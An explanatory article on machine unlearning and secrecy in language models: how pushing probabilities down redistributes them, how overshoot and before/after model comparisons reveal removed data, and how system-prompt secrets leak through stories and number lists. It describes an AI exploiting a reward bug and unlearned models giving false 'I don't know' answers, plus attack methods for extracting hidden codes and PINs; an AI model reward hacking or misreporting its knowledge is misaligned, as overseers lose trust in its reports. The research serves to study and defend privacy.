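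Ren accepts that the pushes cancel when both replies follow the same context, but notes that the replies share a context only up to the first token where they differ. If one reply begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the model predicts the later tokens from different contexts, and the pushes no longer cancel. Ren tested this on a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. Raising the probability of random sequences flattened the model's predictions, but raising some and lowering an equal number made them more peaked.

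This explanation is reasonable for long replies, but it can't account for the one-token experiments, which have no later tokens. The explanation based on vectors covers those experiments, though Razin and colleagues acknowledge that for longer replies it is hard to say in general what will gain probability. Both mechanisms probably operate in ordinary DPO.

The dispute matters less for unlearning, because gradient ascent and NPO, used alone, have no preferred reply to cancel the squeeze. The vector calculation applies to them too. Without a preferred token, training moves the internal state away from the target's vector, which also tends to lower the logits of tokens with similar vectors.

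### Penalties for wrong solutions

Reinforcement learning also pushes probabilities down. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, a model attempts each problem several times. Training then makes the attempts that did better than average more likely and the rest less likely.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how one such update changes the probability of correct solutions. On many math problems the probability hardly rose, and on some it fell. When they left out the pushes against wrong solutions, it rose several times as much on many of the problems. They found that GRPO penalizes every token of a wrong solution equally, although a wrong solution often contains many correct steps. Penalizing a step that also appears in correct solutions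 makes those solutions less likely too.

Yet leaving out all the negative pushes made the final model worse, by an average of 1.3 percentage points across five math benchmarks. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models using only the pushes against wrong solutions, and this worked well. The paper attributes this to probability moving to other plausible candidates that the model already favored. That helps in mathematics if the model's next choice is often correct. In unlearning, the same process only replaces the target with the model's next choice, which may differ from what a model never trained on the target would say.

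### What the redistributed probability reveals

The answers that gain probability mostly show which other answers were already likely under the model. In the four-answer example, the logits of B, C and D each rise by that answer's own probability, so the three stay in the same order after the push on A. Someone who sees B at 0.36 learns that B was the second most likely answer, but gets at most a hint about which answer was above it.

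The target's fall in probability is much more revealing to someone who has a copy of the model from before the training. The target is the only answer whose logit goes down, so it always has the largest proportional drop. After the push on D, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 118%, 83%, 72% and 25% of their old values. B and C have fallen too, so identifying the target requires comparing the sizes of the drops. Anyone can do this when a developer releases a model's weights and later releases an unlearned version.

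Without the earlier copy of the model, the reader has to know roughly how a model without this training would answer. A low probability stands out only for an answer that such a model would often give.

A model trained toward wrong answers can be informative for the same reason as Ben's test paper. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) trained one copy of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice science questions and another on randomly chosen wrong answers, then used both copies together to choose an answer. Increasing the wrong examples from 64 to 128 added nearly 15% to the accuracy, while doubling the correct examples added less than 1% on average. A few dozen wrong answers can hardly teach a model much science, so the paper concludes that they bring out knowledge it already had.

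### Passwords seen only as things to avoid

In all these examples, the model already knew the target. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, asks whether a model could learn something from being trained to avoid it. Roger imagines an AI system that finds a bug in its developer's code and exploits it to earn a higher reward. The developer can't fix the bug, so the developer gives the lowest possible reward to every example that exploits the bug. The model might memorize the bug to avoid it, and then use it somewhere else.

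To test this, Roger used passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn at random from a set of 26. The model was Pythia-160M, a small language model with 160 million weights. Roger picked 2,560 passwords for it to avoid and repeated each one 60 times in the training data. The training had three phases:

1. The model learned to produce random passwords after the word "regular". With nothing to memorize, the best it could do was to give each of the 26 tokens a probability of 1/26, or 3.85%.
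2. DPO trained the model to prefer random passwords to the 2,560 chosen ones after "regular", so that the chosen ones became extremely unlikely.
3. The model learned to produce 95% of the chosen passwords after a different word, "reverse". The training from the first two phases continued alongside.

The test used the remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, which appeared only as the rejected half of a pair. If the model had only learned a list of passwords to give after "reverse", these 128 should have been no more likely there than any other string.

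On average over eight runs, the model gave the tokens of held-out passwords a probability of about 4.35%, which is 13% higher than the 3.85% expected without any memorization. Compounded over 16 tokens, this made a typical held-out password about seven times as likely as a random guess. That increase is only 2.8 of the 75 bits needed to specify a password, so nobody could have extracted one by asking the model for it.

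The 13% comes from the moment in the third phase when the held-out passwords were most likely, and choosing the best moment inflates any result a little. Roger checked for this by scoring random passwords the same way, and they scored slightly below 1/26. An effect this large would also be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0003).

But the effect needed special conditions. It disappeared when Roger left out the words "regular" and "reverse", which indicated the behavior to show. Roger also had to freeze the second half of the network during the second phase, which forced the model to store the passwords in its earlier layers, where other behavior could draw on them. Even then, the effect appeared only in some Pythia models, when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of those to avoid. The experiment shows that a model can reuse information it learned only in order to avoid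 it, but gives little idea of how often this happens in normal training.

Roger contrasts this with jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to say things its developer trained it not to say. A jailbreak usually brings out material the model learned in its original training, before it learned to refuse. Roger's model could have learned the held-out passwords only from the training meant to suppress them.

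### Why avoiding a string can require storing it

The passwords to avoid looked just like the random ones the model still had to produce. No general rule separated the two groups, so the model could treat them differently only by storing something about each password to avoid.

The model writes one token at a time, and this determines how much it has to store. There are 17,576 possible three-token openings and only 2,560 passwords to avoid, so about 86% of those passwords have an opening that no other password on the list shares. After such an opening, the model can make the password unlikely by lowering the probability of the password's next token. To do that, it has to store which of the 26 tokens comes next, which takes 4.7 bits.

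Roger notes that this kind of memorization would let a user who can see the logits extract sensitive information by looking for abnormally low ones. If the model lowers the probability of every token in a 16-token password, someone who knows the first three tokens could recover the other 13 by picking the least likely token at each step. But the model can make the whole password unlikely by giving a single token a probability near zero, and the user would then learn only that token.

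A model can reveal the password by avoiding it, even if it never produces the password after "reverse". Roger needed an elaborate setup to make the held-out passwords 13% more likely in a new context, but the second phase alone made them extremely unlikely in the old one.

Roger also sketches a circuit that would explain the reuse. One part of the network detects the opening and retrieves the next token, while another part lowers or raises that token's logit depending on the first word of the prompt. Changing that word from "regular" to "reverse" would then flip the sign of the adjustment without changing the memory. This is only an illustration. If Roger's network had worked this neatly, it would have produced the held-out passwords far more often than it did.

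A model can avoid a string without storing it if it also avoids everything similar. For example, a model that refuses to write any password needs no information about a particular one. A filter outside the model can block one password without containing it by storing a *hash*, a short code computed from the password that is very hard to reverse, and blocking any output with the same code. But the filter can check the finished text, while the model has to lower the right token's probability before that token appears.

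There seems to be no published replication of Roger's experiment. The nearest later work is *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), which fine-tuned models on insecure code labeled with warnings such as "do not use". These models wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for models trained on the same code without warnings and 16.7% for models trained on neither. The effect is far larger than Roger's, but it has a simpler cause. The models were trained with the ordinary loss, which raises the probability of every token in the text, including the code after the warning. Roger's training lowered the probability of the held-out passwords every time they appeared.

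## Unlearning that goes past ignorance

In Roger's experiment, the passwords to avoid became far less likely than random ones. Unlearning can similarly *overshoot*, making whole documents less likely than they would be under a model that had never seen them. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 per token on a text from its training data, and a reference model retrained without the text would have a loss of 3. The developer wants to raise the loss to 3, but gradient ascent may raise it to 9. The model then gives a typical token of the text a probability of about 1 in 8,100, while the reference model would give it about 1 in 20.

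Hardly any ordinary text has a loss of 9, so anyone who can measure the loss can tell that someone removed this text. Researchers call this the *Streisand effect*, after Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

### Membership inference

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The simplest attack measures the model's loss on the example and classifies it as training data if the loss is low, because models usually have a lower loss on texts they trained on. A stronger attack trains many models, some with the example and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles more. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui et al., 2026) describes this attack as one of the best available.

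After overshoot, the simple attack gets every removed text wrong. These consistent errors still reveal information about the removed texts because an attacker can reverse the answers, though a developer might take the errors as proof that the unlearning succeeded.

Researchers first noticed this problem in image classifiers. In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) removed one class of images from each model and ran a membership attack on that class. A success rate near 100% meant that the model had forgotten little. They aimed to match the rate for a model retrained without that class, and treated a rate near 0% as a possible sign of the Streisand effect. The attack's success rate was 0% against Fisher Forgetting, a method that adds noise to the weights that matter most for the removed data. Gradient ascent went too far on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the rate was well below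 the retrained model's, but not far enough on celebrity faces, where the attack still had a high success rate.

To see why 0% is suspicious, suppose the attack mislabels 40% of unseen images as training images. The chance that it would mislabel none of ten unseen images is then only 0.6%. If it mislabels none of ten similar images, somebody has probably tampered with how the model treats them.

Researchers often summarize an attack by its *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen example from one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the groups. Scores with an AUC of 0.1 separate them as well as scores with an AUC of 0.9, because reversing the order of the scores changes 0.1 to 0.9.

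Peleg and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to three models and three topics, and reported membership scores as AUCs. The lowest was 0.102, for Llama-3-8B after gradient ascent on Star Wars. An AUC of 0.102 is as informative as one of 0.898. All nine gradient-ascent models scored zero on word overlap with the correct answers, which did not reflect the large differences in their AUCs, from 0.10 to 0.70.

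Still, these numbers are weak evidence of overshoot. The attack compared questions on the removed topic with questions on unrelated topics, and the untouched models already scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Some of that separation may come from the difference in topic, in which case even a retrained reference might not score 0.5. The paper also describes the direction of the score in two contradictory ways, so a low value doesn't show whether the removed answers became more or less likely than the others. A better test would compare the removed questions with unseen questions on the same topic, and would score a retrained model on the same two sets.

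Language models can also overshoot in ways that can be detected without measuring loss. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) lists stock refusals, along with extreme jumps in loss, as strong signs that an example was in the forget set. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) notes that capping the gradients to prevent overshoot makes training more stable but may leave sensitive information in place.

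### Measuring overshoot against a retrained model

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) uses models small enough to retrain. Yang and Yeung taught each model eight invented facts, four to forget and four to keep, mixed with ordinary text. They then trained a reference model on the same material without the four facts to forget. They used nine models with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights and trained each with five random seeds, which gave 45 cases. Applying five kinds of unlearning method to these produced 820 unlearned models.

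Gradient ascent and NPO pushed the loss on the facts to forget far above the reference model's. The loss on the facts to keep fell toward zero, also far from the reference, probably because Yang and Yeung had added a retain loss that kept training the model on those facts. Yang and Yeung measured the distance to the reference by *KL divergence*, which is zero only if two models give every answer the same probability. It was 5 to 7 for gradient ascent and NPO, even after a search over 32 combinations of settings, and 2 to 4 for two methods that try to return the model to its earlier state.

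Yang and Yeung calculated these distances on the phrasings used in training, which they describe as the usual practice. They found that this measure could be badly misleading when they tested paraphrases that had not been used in training. Unlearned models that were adequate by this measure had a loss on the paraphrased facts 2.82 *nats* below the level for facts they had never learned. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural, and a loss 2.82 nats lower makes an answer about 17 times as likely. The models had learned to avoid certain wordings of the facts but still retained the facts.

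A model can overshoot and still retain knowledge of the removed fact. Heavy unlearning damages a model in general, which raises its loss on everything. Its loss on a removed fact can then be far above the reference's but still below its own loss on a similar fact it was never trained on. Yang and Yeung compared removed facts with unfamiliar ones in this way and found signs of remaining knowledge in 77% to 87% of the models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or a third loss-based method.

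The experiment gives good evidence that gradient ascent and NPO overshoot, but weaker evidence that the alternatives end up in the right place. The finding that the alternatives come about twice as close to the reference relies on a measure that Yang and Yeung went on to discredit. Only 38 of the 820 models passed a stricter test that included paraphrases, and 29 of those belonged to the model family with the loosest tolerance. One of the two methods that had come closer to the reference never passed, and the other passed 4% of the time, the same as gradient ascent and NPO.

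### One-sided and two-sided tests

Most tests of unlearning measure remaining knowledge, so a model can pass by being less likely to give the answer than a model that never learned it. Yang and Yeung built a careful test of this kind and then measured how much it missed.

The test compares the four removed facts with 16 similar facts that no model ever learned. For each fact, it subtracts the loss of the original model, which hadn't learned any of the invented facts, from the loss of the unlearned model. The unlearned model fails if these differences are significantly lower for the removed facts. The subtraction accounts for some facts being harder to guess than others, and using the same unlearned model for both groups keeps general damage from being mistaken for forgetting.

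The test needs enough comparison facts to produce a significant result. With four removed facts and four unfamiliar ones, there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight rank lowest, so the most extreme result would happen by chance once in 70 times, or 1.4%. Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 models in each case and corrected for that many tests, so a model failed only if its result had at most a 0.25% chance of occurring. No model could have failed with only four unfamiliar facts. With 16, there are 4,845 possible choices, which lowers the smallest possible chance to 0.02%. None of the 820 models failed the test with four unfamiliar facts, and 498 failed the test with 16.

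The larger test works well for its purpose, rejecting the model that still had all its knowledge in all 45 cases and accepting the retrained reference in 44. But Yang and Yeung also tested a model that kept its knowledge and had a fixed 10 subtracted from the logits of the removed answers, which cuts the odds of each answer token by a factor of about 22,000. The test accepted this model in 28 of the 45 cases because it is one-sided and does not reject a model for making an answer too unlikely.

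A two-sided test checks whether the model is close enough to the reference in either direction. Only 28% of the 322 models that passed the one-sided test also passed a two-sided one. Adding two-sided checks also caught the penalized model in most cases, but it still passed in 12 of the 45, where the penalty happened to bring its loss close to the reference's. A two-sided test on outputs can therefore rule out overshoot, but it can't prove ignorance, because a developer can tune a suppressed model until its outputs look right. Yang and Yeung note that such a model would relearn the facts almost at once, so a relearning test could catch it.

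The privacy-leakage score in MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning in language models, is also two-sided. It takes the unlearned model's AUC for telling removed texts from comparable texts that the model never saw, subtracts the retrained model's AUC, and divides the result by the retrained model's AUC. If the retrained model scores 0.5, unlearned models with AUCs of 0.9 and 0.1 are both 80% away from it, in opposite directions. A developer who looked only for the lowest AUC would prefer the second model, although it leaks as much as the first.

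Any two-sided test needs a tolerance for the randomness of training. When Yang and Yeung retrained their references, the loss on a single fact could shift by about 0.8 to 2.9 nats, depending on the model family. Fixed pass marks were not adjusted for this variation or the difficulty of the task, and the reference itself passed all of them in only one of the 45 cases.

The developer also has to choose the right loss to aim for, and using the loss on unfamiliar questions as a substitute for the reference can cause overshoot. On TOFU, the questions about invented authors, a retrained model had a loss of only 0.5 to 2 on the removed questions, because it could predict much of the answers from their style. Its loss on new questions about other invented facts was around 8. Pushing the loss on the removed answers to 8 would make them much less likely than they are under the retrained model.

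### Subtracting what the model learned

*Task-vector negation* works directly on the weights. The developer trains a copy of the original model on the forget set alone and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. The result is a long list of numbers, the task vector, which records how learning the forget set changed each weight. The developer then subtracts some multiple of it from the model that needs to forget:

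new weights = current weights − c × (weights after learning only the forget set − original weights)

If weights had an additive effect on the logits, c = 1 would cancel the learning exactly. Suppose the original model gives each answer to a yes/no question a 50% probability, and learning the fact adds 3 to the logit gap, raising the probability of the learned answer to 95%. With c at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, that probability becomes 82%, 50%, 18% and 5%. The 5% is as informative about the fact as the 95% before unlearning, with the sign of the logit gap reversed.

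Real networks aren't additive, so nobody can rely on c = 1. Yang and Yeung tried all four of these values. They found that changing the weights this way made forgetting generalize better to new phrasings than training on a loss did, but it also did more damage to the facts the model should keep.

### Training toward uncertainty

Lowering an answer's probability has no natural stopping point, but a method can instead specify the probabilities the model should end up with. Sun and colleagues hold that an unlearned model should be as unsure of the answer as one trained without the fact, and they measure this uncertainty by entropy. Training the model to give a few false answers leaves the entropy too low, and the right answer may reappear if a later question rules out the false ones.

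For their own method, they had a language model write 20 passages about the person to forget and turn them into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. They then trained the model to give every option the same probability. Nobody has to know the correct answers, since the training flattens whatever preference the model has. A second loss keeps the model's original probabilities on questions about 100 celebrities, so that the model doesn't learn to answer every question this way.

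Sun and colleagues compared this with an obfuscation method that trains a model on passages about other people with the names swapped. They used Llama-3.1-8B and tried to make it forget ten people, two at a time.

| Model | Open questions refused | Accuracy on five options | Entropy on five options (maximum 1.61 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 74% | 0.18 |
| Obfuscated | 9% | 37% | 1.10 |
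| Flattened | 93% | 19% | 1.61 |

The obfuscated model usually answered open questions wrongly, but when given options, it chose the right one nearly twice as often as chance. For one pair of people, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 49% for the original model. It also gave extra probability to the false answers it was trained on, which could reveal to a reader which answers the developer had planted.

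On yes/no questions, the obfuscated model answered yes to every suggestion about the person, so it scored 100% when the suggestion was true and 0% when it was false. These scores don't measure its knowledge, because its answer never changed. The probabilities behind those answers might still have differed between true and false suggestions.

The flattened model was much less certain. Its average entropy on true suggestions was 0.65 nats out of a possible 0.69, equivalent to a split of about 64% to 36%. But its answer was still yes for 78% of the true suggestions, compared with 58% to 75% of the false ones, depending on how Sun and colleagues chose them. The difference could be a trace of the original knowledge, or it could be chance, because there were only 23 true suggestions.

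Sun and colleagues conclude that their method removes knowledge, reasoning that removal is the easiest way for a model to become equally unsure about hundreds of questions. The change did carry over to yes/no and open questions, which the method had not trained on. However, a model could do the same by recognizing the person's name and ignoring what it knows. The refusal rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers adjusted the learning rate until the model refused. The flattening also spread to related facts, such as where Rantzau is, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them fell from 77% to 63%.

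### Whether a flat distribution marks the removal

Sun and colleagues never trained a model without the facts, so they did not test their criterion directly. They used the maximum entropy as a stand-in, but a model trained without the facts usually isn't that uncertain. Even with no training data about Wilhelm Wattenbach, it can use his name to favor birthplaces in German-speaking areas. Suppose it gives five options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, for an entropy of 1.39 nats. A model that gives each option 20% has an entropy of 1.61 nats, so it is more uncertain than the model trained without the facts.

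Chen and colleagues saw this in image classifiers. One of their comparison methods trained the model on the removed images with random labels. This made the model far less certain about those images than the retrained reference was, and Chen and colleagues warned that an attacker might notice the images more easily as a result. The retrained reference placed most of the removed images in similar classes, with some uncertainty, so their own method aims to reproduce that behavior.

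A perfectly flat distribution can therefore be a sign of removal. Someone who asked where a hundred little-known historians were born might notice that the model slightly favored some answers for nearly all of them but none for Wattenbach. This would reveal that he was on the list of people to forget, but not where he was born. Being on that list may itself be sensitive for a person who asked a company to delete their data.

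A less conspicuous target would be the distribution the model gives for an invented person with a similar name. If there is a copy of the model from before it learned the facts, training can aim for that copy's answers. Yang and Yeung tried this, and on TOFU it came within a KL divergence of 0.1 of the retrained reference, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 for gradient ascent and NPO. But when they used their own invented facts, the models trained this way still retained the facts under paraphrase. Choosing the right target probabilities prevents overshoot on the training questions but doesn't ensure that the model forgets the facts.

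### False "I don't know" answers

Another way to check for ignorance is to offer the model "I don't know" as an answer. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, added it as a fifth option to the biology questions in WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They tested nine unlearning methods, and models trained with gradient ascent or related methods chose the new option most often, which looked like honest ignorance.

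But when Gu and colleagues replaced the text of option E with "I like the weather in California", these models chose it about as often as before. Shuffling the options showed that the NPO model had been choosing the last position, regardless of its text. It now picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the sentence about the weather 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

Gu and colleagues trace this to the model's first output token. The model concentrated its probability on very few tokens, many of them rare or irrelevant, and gave the correct answer an extremely low probability. It strongly avoided A to D, which left E. This fits the squeezing effect described earlier, in which lowering the probability of unlikely answers moves probability to whatever is already most likely. A model that lacked the knowledge would spread its probability across the options instead of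 concentrating more of it on one position.

Models trained with other methods also gave unreliable answers. Gu and colleagues took a model that had unlearned the biology material by a method that scrambles its internal states, then trained it to say "I don't know". It refused 63% of the questions at first, but it refused both the original question and a follow-up in only 26% of cases. So neither choosing "I don't know" nor saying it once is good evidence of ignorance. A tester can learn more by changing the option's wording and position and asking again.

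### Comparing the model before and after

Even perfect unlearning can reveal what was removed if somebody has access to the old model. The previous section showed that the target is the answer with the largest proportional drop after a single push. Likewise, if a document became much less likely between two versions of a model while similar documents stayed about as likely, the developer probably removed it. Gradient-based unlearning moves the weights in a direction that makes the forget set less likely, so the opposite direction points back toward the removed data.

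In task-vector negation, someone who has the weights from before and after can subtract the new weights from the original ones to get the task vector multiplied by c. Adding this back to the new weights restores exactly the model that knew the target.

This leak doesn't depend on overshoot. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) studies language models after exact unlearning, where the new model retains as little of the removed text as a retrained one, and extracts that text by comparing the new model with the old one. The reader may have downloaded both versions or saved the old model's logits from an online service before the unlearning. By default, the paper assumes that the reader already has the first half of each removed text, which the comparison needs as a starting point.

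Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, express the advantage of having two models as mutual information. If M records which examples were in the training data, the gain is

I(M; outputs of both models) − I(M; outputs of one model).

They prove that this gain is positive exactly when unlearning changes the model's behavior differently on training examples than on other examples, and they apply this result to the data the model was supposed to keep. In their image classifiers, predictions stayed fairly stable on the kept images but shifted more on unseen ones. The same reasoning applies to removed examples, whose predictions usually change the most.

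Fu and colleagues trained an attack to sort images into removed, kept and unseen ones using the outputs of the original and unlearned models. In one test, the unlearning method had split the training data into parts, trained a separate model on each, and retrained only the models whose part contained a removed image. This method is exact, so it cannot overshoot, but the attack still identified the removed images with an F1 score of 96.5%. F1 combines the share of removed images the attack found with the share of its identifications that were correct. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that comparing the two models reveals more about removed data than attacking the original model alone, including in tests with a 1.3-billion-weight language model.

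Unlearning can also expose people who didn't ask for their data to be removed. Fu and colleagues ran an ordinary membership attack on image classifiers before and after retraining them without the removed images. On CIFAR-10, the attack correctly identified 80% of the kept images as training data before retraining and 91% after.

They also tried three defenses: showing only the chosen label instead of the probabilities, switching off parts of the network at random, and training with differential privacy. All three weakened the attack with some loss of accuracy, and switching off parts of the network at random gave the best balance between protection and accuracy.

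Withdrawing the old model helps only if nobody has kept a copy or saved its outputs, and it makes the unlearning harder to verify. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* points out that if the two models differ enough to prove that the developer deleted something, they also differ enough to reveal what was deleted to a user who can compare them. A developer can show both models to an auditor and only the new one to the public, but this doesn't help if the public has already downloaded the old weights.

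## Models told to hide a word or a number

Instead of using unlearning, a developer can tell a model what to avoid, usually in the *system prompt*, the instructions a company places before the user's message. Holtzman and West give the example of a financial assistant told not to mention that its company is low on capital. Such a model can't be ignorant of the target, because the target is in the text it reads before it picks each token, but its output might still be independent of the target.

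### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West put a secret word in the system prompt and asked the model for a short story. They tested seven models on 15 words, such as "lighthouse", "patience" and "invoice". In the milder version, "don't reveal", they told the model not to mention the word or hint at it. In the stronger version, "actively hide", they told it to write about something unrelated and avoid any themes, imagery or word choices that could be associated with the word.

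None of the stories contained the secret word. But given the word "lighthouse" and the milder instruction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When told to actively hide "patience", it wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the kitchen wall, speeds down a highway and smashes up a desk.

A guesser, by default another copy of the same model, then read two stories with different secrets and picked the one written with a given word. Each model wrote one story per word under each instruction, which makes 105 pairs. The guesser saw every pair in both orders and had to pick the story for each of the two words, for about 420 choices. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table converts each accuracy into bits with the formula for two options.

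| Model | "Don't reveal": accuracy | Bits | "Actively hide": accuracy | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 0.26 | 26.7% | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 0.24 | 25.0% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 0.23 | 47.5% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 0.12 | 26.0% | 0.17 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 0.06 | 30.3% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0.01 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 0.02 | 8.8% | 0.57 |

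The stronger instruction lowered the guesser's accuracy to well below 50% for every model except DeepSeek. A story that avoids patience looks less like a story about patience than an unrelated story does, so the guesser usually picked the wrong one. Reversing its choices gives 75% accuracy for Opus and 91% for GPT-5.4.

The stronger instruction increased the information a choice reveals from about 0.02 to 0.57 bits for GPT-5.4. It also increased this amount for Gemini, Grok and Sonnet, but decreased it for Opus, Llama and DeepSeek.

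Each percentage comes from 420 choices but only 15 stories, so it rests on less evidence than the number of choices suggests. For each word, the guesser in effect compares one story with the 14 others. A story unrelated to its word could still happen to be the best or worst match of the 15, so the score for a single word could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The average over 15 words could easily be 8 points above or below 50% by chance. Opus's 78% and GPT-5.4's 8.8% are far outside that range. GPT-5.4's 42% and Gemini's 45% are inside it, although Holtzman and West report both as statistically significant. GPT-5.4 also scored 41% and 33% with two other sets of words, so under the milder instruction its stories probably do match their secret words slightly less well than unrelated stories would.

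### How much the stories give away

Choosing between two stories is much easier than naming a word from scratch. Given 20 attempts to name the secret word, the guesser succeeded in 45 of 210 trials under "don't reveal" and in only 2 of 210 under "actively hide". A story full of lenses and staircases points to one word, while the absence of patience from a story rules out only one word among thousands. The stronger instruction therefore protects the word well from a reader who has no idea what it might be, but poorly from one who has narrowed it down to two candidates.

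The reader also has to know that the model was avoiding something. Holtzman and West told the guesser this and asked it to look for topics that seemed deliberately absent. Of the six models tested, only Opus (60%) and Grok (70%) then scored above 50%. For GPT-5.4, accuracy rose from 8.8% to 43%, which is so close to chance that the guesser's choices had lost nearly all their information. Reversing the choices of a guesser that hadn't been told worked much better.

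A reader with several stories from the same model can also look for what is missing. Under "actively hide", Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even when the secret was "violin" or "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Someone who knew Sonnet's habits might notice the missing lighthouse, much as Mavis Lever noticed the missing L, although three or four of the other stories had no lighthouse either.

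Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret, with accuracy between 46% and 55% for all five models tested. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so the joke couldn't distinguish between them. Five-paragraph essays revealed almost nothing, with accuracy clearly above chance only for Llama (71%).

Small models leaked little or nothing. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed no leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. Google's Gemma 3 went from 59% at 4 billion weights to over 80% at 12 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models pay closer attention to the system prompt and write more varied stories. But if the small models also had to guess the secrets from their own stories, as was the default, some of the difference may come from their guessing poorly rather than leaking less. A better reader can raise the score, as Opus identified the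 secrets in DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time and DeepSeek itself 78%.

### Secret numbers in ordinary lists

Fairoze and colleagues ran a similar test with numbers. They put a secret code in the system prompt, told the model to keep it completely private, and then made ordinary requests, such as asking for 20 random two-digit numbers. All eight models they tested refused every direct request for the code.

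To read the lists, they trained a *decoder*, usually a small language model that predicts each digit of the code from the text of the replies, without logits or internal states. An attacker can train one without access to anyone's real secrets by putting their own codes into the same public model and using its replies as training data.

With two-digit codes, the decoder got every test code right for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered the whole code 82% of the time for Opus and 44% for Gemini. With eight digits, it got 41% of Gemini's individual digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. For Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the decoder did no better than chance on codes of four or more digits.

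These are the best results from 18 kinds of request and several decoders, so an attacker who had to choose one method in advance might do worse. The two-digit test was also fairly easy, since every code in it had appeared in the decoder's training data. But that is realistic, because an attacker can try all 100 codes beforehand.

### The suppression score

Fairoze and colleagues think the leak comes from avoidance. They measure it with a *suppression score*:

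suppression = 1 − (how often the model outputs its secret) / (how often it would by chance)

By chance, a given two-digit number would make up one in 100 of the numbers in the lists. A model scores 1 if it never outputs its secret number and 0 if it outputs it at the chance rate. Opus scored 0.63, so its secret number made up about one in 270 of the numbers it listed.

Models that suppressed more also leaked more. The rank correlation across the eight models was 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings, but this mostly reflects the gap between models that do both and models that do neither. Among the three leaky models in the comparison, the correlation was 0.50, which with three models means only that two neighbors swapped places between the rankings. Opus suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did (0.63 against 0.69), yet the decoder learned about 2.5 bits from Opus and only 1.1 from GPT-5.4.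 The suppression score can therefore help show whether a model leaks, but not how much.

To test the explanation more directly, Fairoze and colleagues added other two-digit numbers to the prompt that the model was not told to protect. The decoder found the protected number 38% of the time for Opus and 54% for Gemini, while its guesses matched the other numbers no more often than chance. A decoder trained to find protected numbers might miss the others anyway, so the lists themselves are better evidence. Opus output the protected number between 2 and 11 times less often than the unprotected ones, and Gemini never output it. The models avoided the number because they were told to protect it, not just because it was in the prompt.

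### More than elimination

The decoder had far too few numbers to find a two-digit code by elimination. It read up to ten replies to a request, each with 20 to 30 numbers, or at most about 300 in total. If a model chose evenly among the 99 unprotected two-digit numbers, it would take about 513 draws on average for all of them to appear. After 300 draws, about five would still be missing, along with the secret.

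The gap is much wider for four-digit codes. The method that worked best on Opus first asks for 100 random four-digit numbers, and the decoder uses them to guess the code's first digit. If it guesses 7, the next request is for 100 numbers that start with 7, and so on for all four digits. This takes about 400 numbers, while eliminating all 9,999 wrong codes would take about 98,000. Ruling out 400 of 10,000 candidates provides only 0.06 bits of information, but recovering the code 82% of the time corresponds to about 10 bits.

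Part of the gain comes from asking in steps. By the last request only ten numbers fit, so a missing one is easy to see. That doesn't explain the first step, because 1,000 codes start with each digit, and nobody could tell from 100 numbers which group was missing one code. With eight-digit codes, the first digit of Gemini's secret was recoverable every time, although a model that avoided only the secret would leave out just one number in 100 million. The secret must therefore affect a much larger set of numbers, perhaps all those that begin the same way.

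Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, recovered PINs without training a decoder. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, whose weights are public, a four-digit PIN and told it not to reveal the number. They then asked it for lists of ten random even numbers. Next, they put each candidate PIN into the same prompt and calculated how likely the model was to produce those same lists. Their guess was the candidate that made the lists most likely.

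They first discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. They identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly from about 20 of the remaining lists, or 200 numbers, and 36 were among their top five guesses. Just ruling out the 200 listed numbers would give at most 0.03 bits of information about a PIN.

Qwen seems to have included its secret PIN more often than chance would predict, so avoidance may not be the cause here. Before the filtering, about 2% of its lists contained the exact PIN, while any given even number would appear by chance in only 0.2% of them. The result also suggests that small models didn't leak in the story experiment partly because of the reader, since Qwen3-8B is no larger than one of the Llama models that seemed safe.

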